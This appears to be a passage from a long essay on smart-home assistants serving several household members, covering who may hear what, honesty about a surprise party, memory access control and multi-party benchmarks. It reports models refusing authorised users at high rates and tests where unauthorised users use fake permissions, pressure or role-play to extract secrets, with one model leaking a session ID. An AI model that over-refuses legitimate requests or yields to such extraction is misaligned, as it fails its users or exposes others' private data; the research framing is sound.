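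Perhaps the best reply is that somebody must have the final say, or disputes would go unresolved, but it doesn't have to be the same person for everything. *Who's Controlling My Device?* criticises traditional access control for assuming a single trusted user, when residents make conflicting and changing demands on many devices. Ana's responsibility and payment give her a strong claim over her card, her subscriptions and her own messages, but hardly any over the temperature of a room she shares with Ben. For the temperature, the assistant could start from an agreed default and take the middle value, or let them take turns, and neither method depends on who bought the speaker.

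Yang and colleagues likewise treat their benchmark's fixed ranking of users as a convenience for testing. They recommend that real authority should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, with a way for people to contest the assistant's decisions. At home, ownership would cover Ana's card, delegation would let Ben choose the pizza, and consent would cover the default temperature.

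Ben needs a way to contest a decision that doesn't depend on Ana's account. The cheapest option is a wall thermostat that he can turn by hand. This brings back the last-speaker rule and the arguments it causes, but both of them can use the thermostat. Physical switches are often optional extras in smart-home starter kits (He et al.), so a household may have to buy one separately.

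## What the assistant may reveal in front of others

An assistant can follow the right person's instruction and still reveal the answer to the wrong person. Ana is entitled to hear her guest list, and reading it aloud did no harm while she was alone. Once Ben is in the kitchen, reading it aloud ruins the party, because a speaker can be heard by everyone nearby, unlike a phone, which shows its reply to whoever is holding it. The assistant should therefore treat an arrival as a change of audience, even if the newcomer never asks for anything.

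Let $H$ be the set of people who can hear the device, and let $A(h)$ be the set of facts that person $h$ may properly learn. The assistant can say aloud only what every one of them may learn:

$$S(H) = \bigcap_{h \in H} A(h)$$

A new listener can reduce what the assistant may reveal but never add to it. Suppose Ana takes a tablet every evening, has a job interview on Tuesday that Ben knows about, and has invited Tom to the party.

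| Fact | Ana | Ben | Tom | Aloud with all three present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday's weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The guest list | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ana's evening tablet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ana's interview | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The assistant could discuss the guest list with Ana and Tom in the room, but only neutral topics such as the weather when Ben is there too. Ben is much closer to Ana than Tom is, yet Tom may hear something about the party that Ben may not, so ranking people by closeness or authority would give the wrong answer about who may hear what.

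The assistant rarely knows $H$ exactly. A device with only microphones can't detect a silent arrival or hear Ben leave. The assistant shouldn't conclude that Ana is alone just because hers is the only voice, and once somebody has joined, it should probably assume they are still there until she indicates otherwise. This is less convenient for her, but she can always ask for the list on her phone.

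### Contextual integrity

The best-known theory for deciding what an assistant may reveal in front of others is *contextual integrity*, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s. It defines privacy as the flow of information in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it, rather than as secrecy or control over information. For example, a patient who describes an illness to a doctor expects the doctor to share that information with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

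Whether it is proper to share information depends on five things: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as "in confidence". Changing any of them can make proper sharing a violation. When someone joins a conversation partway through, the recipient is usually what changes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also makes privacy depend partly on context. In one of its examples, the model gives out a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one.

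The surprise party is an odd case because people normally have the strongest claim to facts about themselves, but here the information is about Ben and he is the one person who mustn't know it. Ana told the assistant about the party on the understanding that it would help her order things and keep quiet until Saturday. That understanding also allows the assistant to give the shop a delivery address, since the shop needs one, and it ends when Ben walks into the party. A filter for sensitive topics wouldn't help, because an order for forty candles is sensitive only when Ben is listening.

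Ana's tablet raises a different problem, because her medicine reminder goes off at eight without anyone asking, whoever is in the room. If the assistant names the medicine in front of Tom, it gives health information to someone who has no part in her care, but if it stays silent, she may miss a dose. It can say "Ana, you have a reminder" to get her attention and send the details to her phone. With only Ben there, the norm may be different, particularly if he usually asks whether she has taken her medicine.

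The assistant can often reveal just part of the calendar entry. If Ben asks when Ana will be home on Tuesday so that he can start dinner, "she's busy until four" is enough, and he already knows about the interview. If Tom asks, the assistant can give the same answer without mentioning that she is looking for a new job. But even saying that she is busy can give something away, for example to a colleague who knows she told the office she was ill.

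The theory is more useful for identifying what has changed than for working out a particular household's norms. Some couples read each other's messages, while others would be appalled by the idea. The theory also starts from existing expectations, which may be bad. In a home where one partner expects to hear about everything the other does, an assistant that followed the local norm would help that partner monitor the other. Nissenbaum's approach allows people to criticise a norm by asking whether it serves the purposes of the setting, but a kitchen speaker is poorly placed to judge that.

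### OpenAI's confidentiality rule

OpenAI has a root-level rule against revealing privileged information, since an assistant may deal with several parties, including developers, users and outside systems. Under this rule, the assistant shouldn't share private data, or give anyone new access to it, without explicit authorisation. Private data includes content a user has provided through messages, files or connected services. When nothing marks the content as private or shareable, OpenAI tells the assistant to use its judgment and lean towards treating it as confidential.

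This favours Ana, because she never has to say the guest list is secret. The ban also covers paraphrases and hints that would let someone reconstruct the content, so the assistant couldn't tell Ben that it had ordered "supplies for about forty people". Changing a sharing setting also counts as a flow of information, so if Ben asks the assistant to give him access to Ana's calendar, it should treat this like a request to read the calendar aloud.

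Read literally, though, the rule can fail to protect people in a shared home. OpenAI tells the model to treat "the user" as the recipient of its reply unless a higher-level message specifies otherwise. If Ana and Ben both speak in the user role, an assistant that repeats Ana's private information to Ben is only telling the user something the user had already told it. The rule protects Ana only if the model recognizes that a second person is present. A developer can make this much more likely by including a message that lists the recent speakers and who supplied each piece of private content.

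This is the October 2025 wording. OpenAI mentioned no change to confidentiality when it summarised the next two updates, but the October 2026 rewrite may have altered some details.

### When a refusal gives the secret away

Suppose Ben asks what is happening on Saturday and the assistant replies, "I can't talk about that." Ben now knows there is something the assistant can't talk about, even though it hasn't mentioned a party.

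How much he learns depends on how often the assistant refuses when it has nothing to hide. Let $q$ be the probability Ben originally gives to a secret plan for Saturday, and let $r$ be the chance of a refusal when there isn't one. If the assistant always refuses when there is a secret, then after a refusal Ben should believe in one with probability

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,r}$$

Say he starts at 5%.

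| Refusals when there is no secret | Ben's belief in a secret after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 1% of the time | 84% |
| 10% of the time | 34% |
| Half the time | 10% |
| Always | 5% |

If an assistant talks freely about every weekend but one, it more or less reveals to the person asking that it is keeping a secret about that weekend. To conceal the secret completely, it has to refuse just as often when there is nothing to conceal. OpenAI applies the same principle in an example where the model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". When a user asks whether its instructions include that word, the model declines to answer. The refusal doesn't reveal the instruction, because the model would also have declined without it.

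Ben learns more from each reply if the assistant denies his wrong guesses but refuses to comment on correct ones. Starting with 64 equally likely explanations, he needs only six questions to find the right one if each question halves the remaining possibilities. He is unlikely to be that methodical, but asking "Is it about my birthday?" and then "Are people coming?" would be enough.

It is better for the assistant to refuse certain types of request than to refuse everything, which would protect the secret but make the assistant useless. For instance, it might never discuss one person's private orders or unshared calendar entries with another, whatever they contain. Ben would get the same reply whether Ana had a party, a dentist's appointment or nothing on her calendar. He could no longer find out from the assistant whether Ana's new shoes had been dispatched, but that is a minor loss if she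 can share particular entries with him.

The policy also has to cover the moment when Ben arrives. If the assistant stops partway through a list of names whenever he walks in, he will notice. It would be more discreet to send long lists to Ana's phone from the start, or to ask her before reading any names whether she wants them aloud. If the assistant has already started, it can finish the current name and say "the rest is on your phone", which doesn't reveal what kind of list it is.

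### What honesty permits when Ben asks

People who are planning a surprise party usually lie a little. OpenAI's default is that the assistant shouldn't mislead users, developers or third parties, so Ben is covered whether or not he counts as a user. The default rules out false statements, which OpenAI calls lies of commission, and also lies of omission, meaning the deliberate withholding of information that would materially change someone's understanding of the truth. When honesty and confidentiality conflict, OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst:

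1. a good answer
2. a refusal
3. a lie of omission
4. a lie of commission
5. revealing confidential information.

OpenAI says that lying is never justified to protect instructions that are only implicitly confidential. So the assistant shouldn't lie to Ben if Ana merely called it a surprise party, although the ranking alone suggests that it should if that is the only way to protect the party. Even if Ana had explicitly marked the party as confidential, the passage might not justify lying, because it seems to be about secrets that a higher level keeps from a lower one, such as a developer's instructions, and Ana and Ben are at the same level.

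Under these rules, Ana could also get the assistant to lie by explicitly overriding honesty, which is only a user-level default. She could say, "If Ben asks, tell him we're going to my mother's." But if Ben then said, "Tell me the truth", his later instruction would replace hers. He can't cancel the confidentiality rule in the same way, because it is at root level, so the assistant still shouldn't tell him about the party.

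The possible replies differ in both secrecy and honesty:

| Reply to "What's happening on Saturday?" | Keeps the secret? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana is throwing you a party" | No | Yes |
| "I can't talk about Saturday" | Barely | Yes |
| "I only discuss your own calendar, and it's empty on Saturday" | Yes, if this is its usual reply | Yes, if Ben understands the limit |
| "Nothing, as far as I know" | Yes | No |
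| "You're going to Ana's mother's" | Until he rings her mother | No |

The third reply is best. The assistant tells Ben which calendar it checked, and he can ask Ana about the rest. Someone could still call this a lie of omission, since Ben may think he has a free weekend. But the reply would be much closer to a deception if it left out the first half and said only "your calendar is empty."

One of OpenAI's examples does involve a possible second listener. When someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model should allow for a parent listening with a child. It replies that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, and that the special feeling is what matters. This reply contains nothing false and works for either audience. The same approach wouldn't work with Ben, because such a noncommittal answer about his plans for Saturday would make him suspicious.

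*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) takes a similar position. It says Claude should be honest and considerate towards people in a conversation who aren't its principals, such as the other party when Claude is translating for someone, but shouldn't represent their interests. So if Ben is a non-principal in Ana's planning session, Claude can keep her secret but must be honest in what it does tell him. The document also describes an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather. Claude should follow the instruction and, if a customer asks about the weather, say that it can't discuss it.

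This may be too strict for a party. A lie that protects a treat for Ben isn't flattery, and he will probably be glad of it afterwards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarises the company's rule as excluding white lies that could amount to flattery and work against the user's interest, which doesn't obviously describe this one. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely than he does. He allows himself a brief deception for a good joke, provided that it is harmless and he reveals it within a few minutes. That standard would rule out deceiving Ben for the week it takes to plan a party.

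The better argument for strictness is that an assistant can't easily tell a happy secret from an unhappy one. If it will lie to Ben about a party because Ana asked, it will presumably also lie about a loan she has taken out in both their names. Anthropic adds, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as the systems become more capable and influential. After Saturday, Ben would know that the speaker in his kitchen lies to him on request. The assistant gains little by lying, since a consistent refusal protects the party nearly as well and Ana can tell the story about her mother herself.

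### Keeping memories apart

So far, the secret has been in the model's input, and the model has had to avoid revealing it. Leaving the secret out is safer whenever it isn't needed.

The simplest way to keep one person's information from another is to give each person a separate memory. When the device recognises Ben's voice, the software loads only what Ben has told it, so the model can't reveal a guest list that was never loaded. But this protection depends on recognising the voice correctly, and it makes information that both people need harder to share. If Ana mentions that the plumber is coming at ten on Thursday, the assistant can't tell Ben when he asks unless she has told it to save the visit somewhere they can both see it.

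Separate memories also don't cover the current conversation. Ana has been planning the party for the past ten minutes, so her words are in the transcript and not just in a memory file. If the software adds Ben's question to the end of that transcript, the model can read everything she said when it answers him. The developer would need to start a new session for Ben and set Ana's aside until she returns.

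Shared memory with access control is more flexible. All the entries go into one store, and each has a label that records who supplied it and who may learn it. Let $R(m)$ be the set of people allowed to learn entry $m$. Before an answer that the device will speak aloud, the software gives the model only the entries for which

$$H \subseteq R(m)$$

so that everyone in the audience is on the list. The plumber's visit might be open to Ana and Ben, and the guest list to Ana and Tom. If Ana asks about Saturday while Ben is in the room, the software holds back the guest list even though she is the one asking.

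The labels have to carry over to anything the assistant works out from the entries. Suppose Ana and Ben may both see that groceries cost $100 this week, but only Ana may see the $80 for decorations. If the assistant tells Ben that the household spent $180, he can do the subtraction. The total needs the stricter of the two labels, or more generally

$$R(\text{answer}) = R(m_1) \cap R(m_2)$$

for an answer based on entries $m_1$ and $m_2$. This is safe but restrictive, because Ben can no longer find out what his own household spent. OpenAI recommends something similar when assistants use outside tools that can accept such labels. The assistant should pass on information about where data came from, how sensitive it is and how the tool should handle it.

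Few people would label every remark they make in a kitchen, so the software needs sensible defaults. Facts about the home, such as the plumber's visit, could be open to the adults who live there, while facts about one person could be visible only to whoever supplied them. When a remark fits neither category, the assistant can ask, "Should Ben see this too?", preferably while Ben is still out of the room. The assistant will sometimes guess wrong, and revealing an entry by mistake is worse than hiding one, because Ana can share a hidden entry in a few seconds but can't make Ben forget about the party once he has heard of it.

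Two other measures control the answer instead of the memory. The assistant can stop giving personal answers aloud when it hears an unfamiliar voice. This would keep Tom from hearing them on Ana's tablet, but it wouldn't keep the party secret from Ben, whose voice is familiar. The assistant can also send an answer to a private screen, which hides it from both Ben and Tom as long as they can't see message previews on Ana's phone. Ben may still wonder why she has to check her phone to find out what is happening on Saturday, so this works best if the assistant routinely sends personal answers there.

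### What products do

Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* describes a setting for "personal results", which include results from Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Photos, and private YouTube playlists. A household can turn them on for the whole home and then off for a particular device, so someone could have their calendar available in the bedroom but not in the kitchen. This is a crude way to control who sees or hears the results, but it doesn't depend on recognising anyone.

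If Voice Match is on, the assistant won't give Ana's personal results to a voice it doesn't recognise as hers. If she turns Voice Match off, personal results turn off too. She can turn them back on without Voice Match, but then anyone can access them. Someone who does this because the device keeps failing to recognise her might not realise that she has opened her calendar to every visitor.

As Google describes it, Voice Match checks who is asking but doesn't check whether anyone else is listening. If Ana asks about Saturday with Ben beside her, her voice matches and the setting allows the answer. With personal results on, a smart display also shows upcoming calendar events without being asked, and anyone nearby can see them or act on them. Ana can prevent this by selecting "Never show proactively" in the display's settings. The personal results setting doesn't control the photos that the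 display shows when idle or features from other companies' apps, such as Spotify.

Shared media accounts can also reveal information about their owner. Google handles a guest's requests for films and television programmes as it does requests for music, through an enrolled user's services, so Tom learns at least which services Ana subscribes to. He may learn much more if her YouTube suggestions appear on the screen. A week of searching for party games would show up there. Google treats this sharing as a convenience, which is mostly true for music.

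If Ana stops Amazon from saving Alexa voice recordings, she gains some privacy from the company, but Alexa can no longer use voice IDs to keep her information from other people in the house.

ChatGPT's group chats, which people could join partway through, took a different approach. OpenAI piloted the feature in four countries in November 2025, and its *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a worldwide release a week later. When a user added someone to an existing chat, ChatGPT copied the conversation into a new group chat and left the original separate. The newcomer would therefore have found everything Ana wrote before the invitation, but nothing she wrote in the original chat afterwards.

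In group chats, ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory or create new memories. If Ana had invited Ben to a chat about holidays, ChatGPT couldn't have brought up a party she had planned in another conversation. But if she had invited him to the chat where she was planning the party, he could have scrolled up and read the guest list.

People had to accept an invitation to join, and everyone could see who was in the chat. Members had less control over who was invited, since one link could bring in up to twenty people and any member could pass it on. Ana might have invited Tom, who then forwarded the link to Ben. Members could remove any other participant except the group's creator, but the person they removed might already have read the earlier messages.

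In *Feature Request*, a post on the company's forum, a user complained that without memory they had to repeat the same context and ChatGPT treated the group's creator like a stranger. The user proposed an option to load only the creator's memory, arguing that this would prevent privacy problems. The option would stop ChatGPT from mixing people up and would protect the other members, but the creator's memories could then surface in front of the whole group.

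Nobody has been able to start or join a ChatGPT group chat since 9 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, existing chats are read-only in the UK, while people elsewhere can keep writing in theirs for now. The history remains available. The company says it wants a simpler product and is still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative. It doesn't mention privacy as a reason.

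OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a feature, introduced in October 2026, that lets people stay signed in to two accounts on one phone and switch between them. Each account keeps its own chats and memory. A couple who share a device could use this to keep their secrets separate, if each remembers to switch before speaking. But Ben, walking into the kitchen with a question about Saturday, would have no reason to think of switching accounts.

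## How well current models serve several people at once

If the software puts everything Ana and Ben say into one transcript, the model has to work out who wants what, who may overrule whom and who may hear the answer. Researchers have tested models on all three, but mostly in office settings and typed group chats. Only a few tests use speech.

### Three kinds of office work

The broadest test is Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built around their weighted-sum model of serving several people. They tested 26 AI models on three kinds of office work with simulated staff.

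In the first, several people give the model instructions at once. A chief executive might tell it to halt a project and announce this to the company, while an engineer asks it to continue the project and post updates on a personal blog. The prompt gives each person's authority level, and the higher level wins. One score covers which instructions the model accepts. If $A$ is the set it accepts and $V$ is the set it should accept, the score is

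$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

If a model should accept four instructions but accepts only three of them, plus one it should refuse, it scores 6/8, or 75%. A second score, execution accuracy, is the share of checkable requirements, such as staying under 100 words, that the model's answer meets.

In the second kind of work, the model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. Authorised and unauthorised people question it for up to ten rounds. In three of the four versions, the unauthorised people try fake permissions, pressure or role-play. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who get nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for.

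The third task is to find a meeting time that suits everyone who has to attend. In half of the 216 cases, people state their availability at the start, and in the other half the model has to ask.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Scheduling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
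| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, has the best average score because none of its scores is weak. It still fails in one of every five attempts to arrange a meeting.

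Models carry out instructions less accurately when people disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol's execution accuracy falls from 94.2 when requests are compatible to 86.8 when they conflict, and GLM-5.3's falls from 94.2 to 91.2. But conflict may not be the whole cause. Yang and colleagues also gave four older models only the top-ranked person's request. The two weaker models improved, but GPT-5.2 did no better and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse. Even with only that request, both scored lower on the conflict cases than on the compatible ones, so the conflict cases probably contain harder tasks. Nobody has published the same check for GPT-5.6 Sol.

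In another variation, which is more worrying for a home, the researchers gave the most authority to people with the most junior job titles and told the model that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models coped, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's execution accuracy fell by 6.7 points, so it was partly relying on the titles. A home assistant with this habit might favour whoever sounds like the head of the household, even if the settings give someone else more authority.

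### Why privacy and usefulness go together

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 99.9 on privacy but 60.4 on utility. The low utility score makes the privacy score much less impressive, because a model can score 100 on privacy by refusing everybody, which would give it 0 on utility. Answering everybody would reverse those scores. An assistant with GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would keep the party secret from Ben, but about two times in five it would also refuse to read Ana her own guest list.

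If 100 authorised and 100 unauthorised people asked for something, Claude Sonnet 5 would, going by the scores, serve about 24 more of the authorised people than GPT-5.6 Sol, but would also leak to about 9 more of the unauthorised people. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore the better choice only if a leak is at least 2.7 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If nine in ten of the people asking are authorised, as in many homes, a leak has to be about 24 times as bad. A model can still do better on both scores, as GLM-5.3 does compared with Claude Sonnet 5.

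Privacy also tends to weaken as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falls from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In one transcript, an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first refuses an unauthorised user, then reveals a secret session ID while still saying that access to the vault is prohibited. Few family members would be as determined as that user, but Ben could keep asking about Saturday all week.

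Models can treat a person differently when others are present, so developers can't assume that an assistant that behaves well with one person will behave the same way with several. GPT-5.2 served 99.5% of authorised users when they were alone with it, but only 60.3% when others were in the conversation. It was also worse at withholding information from unauthorised users when they were alone with it, with a privacy score of 68.1 compared with 100 in a group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern on privacy, scoring 89.6 with one user and 78.3 in a group.

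Much of the difficulty in scheduling also comes from telling participants apart. Four models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often under the same constraints when a single organiser answered for everybody's calendar. In one conversation, a participant called Rupert told Llama 3 70B that Wednesday at 10:30 was impossible, but the model announced that everyone had agreed on that time and listed him as attending.

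To check that the cases were realistic, Yang and colleagues had three people rate each of 60 access and scheduling cases, along with a model's response. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raters gave an average of 4.18 for plausibility, 4.75 for whether the case required telling users apart, 4.67 for whether the response really broke the policy or missed the goal, and 3.68 for how serious the consequences were. They didn't rate any of the cases with conflicting instructions.

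These ratings support Muses-Bench as a test of office assistants, but it leaves out much of what an assistant in a kitchen would face. Everyone in the benchmark is an office worker, and the model gets each person's name and their rank or permissions in text and never has to recognise a voice.

### When the model has to listen

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation much closer to Ana's. One person tells a speech model a secret, and later either the same person or someone else asks about it. The test has 7,107 spoken examples in English and Chinese, mostly with synthetic voices, at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the speaker says not to tell anyone. At the second, the speaker says the secret is "between us", so the model should tell only that speaker. At the third, nobody asks for secrecy, and the model has to infer that something like a worry about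 medical results is private.

Guessing gives about 50% on the second and third levels, and most of the models with public weights scored about that in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the existing models, scored 76% on the second level and 66% on the third. It was right 98.7% of the time when a second speaker asked about something that wasn't secret, so it could follow the conversation. Recordings by 18 volunteers gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the synthetic voices caused the low scores. Training on thousands of hours of such conversations raised the score of an open model, Kimi-Audio, from 50% to 84% on the second level. Models newer than these may do better.

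*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tests two other skills, following who said what and knowing when to speak. It put 12 voice agents into synthetic conversations with three people. In one set, the agents answered questions such as who disagreed with Jack. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which listened to the recordings and didn't have to reply immediately, got 73% right. None of the ten agents built for live conversation got more than 33%.

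The other set is a word game with two teams, each with a leader and a follower. When one team's leader speaks, the other team's follower must answer, and everyone else should keep quiet. All 12 agents scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-Realtime took its turns correctly 76% of the time when it played with one person, so the rules weren't the main obstacle. Adding a line to the prompt saying that there were several speakers made little difference.

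Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored at chance (49.2%) when given a transcript of the game without speaker labels. It scored 98.4% when the transcript had labels as simple as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". The gap is partly due to the test's design, because Shih and colleagues kept only the conversations in which a language model could identify the speakers with such labels but not without them. Still, the result shows that the model can apply the rule when the speakers are labeled. The test's recordings have no background noise or overlapping speech.

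Other tests use real recordings. *M3-SLU* (2025) has 12,873 excerpts, some from noisy dinner parties, and asks models who said what. *MSU-Bench* (2026) covers 16 listening tasks that depend on telling speakers apart. Every model tested had trouble with the complex ones.

### How the errors combine

A home assistant can fail by mistaking the speaker or by applying the household's rules wrongly. Suppose that only the person who placed an order may cancel it, and somebody says "cancel the banner". Say the assistant can tell Ana from Ben 95% of the time and applies the rule correctly 90% of the time. Assume also that the two kinds of error are independent. On average, 100 such requests divide like this:

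| | Applies the rule correctly | Misapplies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right speaker | 85.5 (right result) | 9.5 (wrong result) |
| Wrong speaker | 4.5 (wrong result) | 0.5 (right result by luck) |

The lucky cases are those in which, for example, the assistant takes Ben for Ana and then wrongly refuses "Ana". If $a$ is the chance of identifying the speaker and $b$ the chance of applying the rule correctly, the chance of the right result is

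$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

which here is 86%. If each request is also independent of the others, the chance of getting ten in a row right is only 22%.

Neither assumption is quite realistic. A hurried "cancel it" is hard to recognise and easy to misinterpret, so the two errors may well occur together. Without the first assumption, the 86% could be anything from 85% to 95%. Errors also cluster over time, so more evenings would be free of mistakes and the others would have more of them.

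The formula also helps to interpret the *VoxPrivacy* results. On the second level in English, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 88.4% of the time when it read the conversation with speaker labels, but 66.1% when it listened to it. If $b$ is the labelled score and the errors are independent, then $a$ is about 71%, meaning the model performed as if it correctly judged whether the same person was speaking about 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The estimate is rough because the model may also have misheard some words.

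With a separate voice matcher that was right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 85%. So it seems better for developers to identify the speaker with dedicated software and pass the result to the model as text. Wang and colleagues object that outside voice checks either require everyone to enrol or keep each person's history separate. But a label such as "speaker 2" requires no enrolment, and the model can still see the whole conversation. A stronger objection is that diarization software often gives one person several labels over an evening, so the matcher may be much less than 95% accurate for anyone who hasn't enrolled.

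### Knowing when to keep quiet

An assistant that volunteers information can spoil a surprise. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, studied the timing of such remarks in typed chats among two to four people. After 35 conversations, the 89 participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed. For each message, they then marked the best moment, the range of acceptable moments, or that it shouldn't appear at all.

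When models could see the whole conversation, they picked somebody's ideal moment for a message 57.8% of the time. When they had to decide live, this fell to 19.0%, and 46.4% of their choices came before anyone would have welcomed the message. People who hadn't taken part in the conversation did slightly better, choosing an ideal moment 23.7% of the time and choosing too early 39.7% of the time. The model figures are averages over 28 configurations of 15 models, but the best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, chose an ideal moment 32.8% of the time, more often than the people did.

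The models' written reasoning suggests why they spoke too soon. In 93% of cases, the only reason it gave for speaking was that the message was relevant, and it almost never included the option of waiting. In Ana's kitchen, this could do more than annoy people. If Ben says he might buy some candles, an assistant that looks only at relevance could tell him that forty are already on their way.

*When2Speak* (2026) describes earlier work showing that models need specific training to time their turns. That work used about 120,000 decisions to speak or stay silent, taken from sources such as meetings and the sitcom *Friends*. In the spoken scenes of Ma and colleagues, MiniCPM-o 4.5 correctly answered 49% of the requests that named it when they came earliest in the conversation, but 43% when they came latest. Someone who joins late may therefore get slightly worse answers than the person who started.

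### What groups reveal and remember

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model reveals private facts to a group. The model speaks for one member of a 20-person team and has notes about that person, which might mention an illness. In each of 562 invented chats, a colleague asks an ordinary question, for example about scheduling, and a careless answer would reveal the private fact.

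To compare group and private conversations, the researchers told the model who shouldn't learn the fact. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of private replies and 26.7% of group replies. In the main group test, without that warning, it leaked the fact in 49.0% of replies. The strictest privacy prompt cut this to 9.3%, but the share of useful replies fell from 82.0% to 65.8%. Muses-Bench found a similar trade-off.

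Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models who was present, who already knew the fact and whether it was suitable for the group. Weaker models often lost track of the people. The strongest models sometimes answered every question correctly and still leaked the fact, so teaching a model the norms may not be enough. The researchers point out that families may have different and less explicit norms, which their test doesn't cover.

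Groups also change their minds, and an assistant has to follow the latest decision. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 real Chinese group chats that already included an assistant. In one, nine travellers agree to leave on 1 May and later switch to 30 April. A good reminder must use the new date without anyone pointing out the change. Given the full history, a model scored 0.505 out of 1 on requests that depended on one remembered fact and 0.303 when facts conflicted.

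The best separate memory system recalled facts better than the full history did (0.621 to 0.570) but was much worse at using them to help (0.247 to 0.431), so finding the facts wasn't the main problem. *GroupMemBench* (2026) adds questions whose right answer can depend on who is asking, as it would if Ben and Ana each asked about "my timer". *GateMem* (2026) tests whether memory systems shared by several people also respect access limits and deletion requests, and found that systems with good recall still did so unreliably.

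### Someone who arrives late

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure what a conversational assistant in a home does when somebody joins a conversation partway through. Yang and colleagues defer cases where people enter, leave or change roles to future work. COMMET includes people who interrupt a busy household robot, but it covers whose task comes first, not what the newcomer may hear. In *VoxPrivacy*, the second speaker asks about a secret some time after the first speaker has shared it, so the model never has to stop mid-sentence because someone has walked in.

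Smart-home tests mostly leave out residents other than the user. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests 18 agents on 600 tasks, such as checking devices, working out what a user wants and scheduling appliances, but has no category for tasks involving several people. *SMH-Bench* (2026) compares home benchmarks on features such as memory and long dialogues, but not on the number of people involved.

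*AgentSocialBench* (2026) does include a family scenario, in which four relatives plan a birthday party in a group chat. One of them has lost his job and doesn't want the others to know. His assistant can suggest a backyard party to keep costs down, but it shouldn't say why money is short. The situation is like Ana's, except that each relative has their own assistant and all four are in the chat from the start.

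Software can handle some late arrivals without relying on the model's judgement. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes automatically labelling each fact in shared memory so that it is open only to the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. Ana made her plans alone, so the software would withhold the guest list once it knew that Ben had come in.

A better test for homes would run the same evening with and without Ben walking in, and vary when he arrives. It could then measure whether the assistant stops reading out names in time and how much less useful it becomes to Ana while he is in the room.

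## What is owed to people who give no instructions

Tom has been in Ana's kitchen for an hour and has asked the assistant for one song. The assistant's speaker has also picked up part of what he told Ben about his rent, and a camera by the front door has recorded when he arrived. He didn't agree to any of this. He can't change any settings, and he may not know which company made the speaker. He is a bystander for nearly everything the assistant does that evening, so rules about whose instructions to follow do little to protect him.

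### Two views of a bystander's interests

On one view, the assistant works for its users, and fixed limits protect everyone else, much as a taxi driver goes where passengers ask but must not hit pedestrians. On the other view, the assistant should give some weight to the interests of everyone affected, so an action can be wrong because it is bad enough for one of them, even if no rule forbids it.

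Suppose Tom is staying the night on a sofa bed next to the kitchen, and at eleven Ana asks the assistant to start the robot vacuum.

| | Value to Ana | Value to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 5 | −8 |
| Start at nine tomorrow | 4 | 0 |

No rule forbids noise at eleven, so an assistant that only follows rules starts the vacuum. If it gives Tom's interests a weight of $\lambda$ and Ana's a weight of 1, it compares $5 - 8\lambda$ for vacuuming now with 4 for waiting, and prefers to wait whenever $\lambda$ is more than 1/8. But if Ana's mother arrives at eight and the floor has to be clean by then, waiting is worth nothing to Ana, and the assistant should start now unless $\lambda$ is more than 5/8. A small weight on Tom's interests is therefore enough to make the assistant wait when waiting makes little difference to Ana, but not when she has a good reason to vacuum now.

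Giving weight to everyone's interests causes trouble when people compete. If Ana asks for the last two tickets to a concert, someone who wants to go more than she does may miss out. An assistant that counted that person's interests equally with hers would have no reason to buy the tickets for Ana. The same problem arises if she wants a flat or a job. She also couldn't predict what the assistant would do, because its decision would depend on guesses about people she has never met.

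Defenders of weight can answer that people who try to buy tickets accept that they may lose, whereas Tom never agreed to lie awake. They can add that nobody can list in advance everything that would bother a guest. Limits work well against serious harm but badly against noise, draughts and tactless remarks, which are most of the problems a kitchen assistant is likely to cause a visitor.

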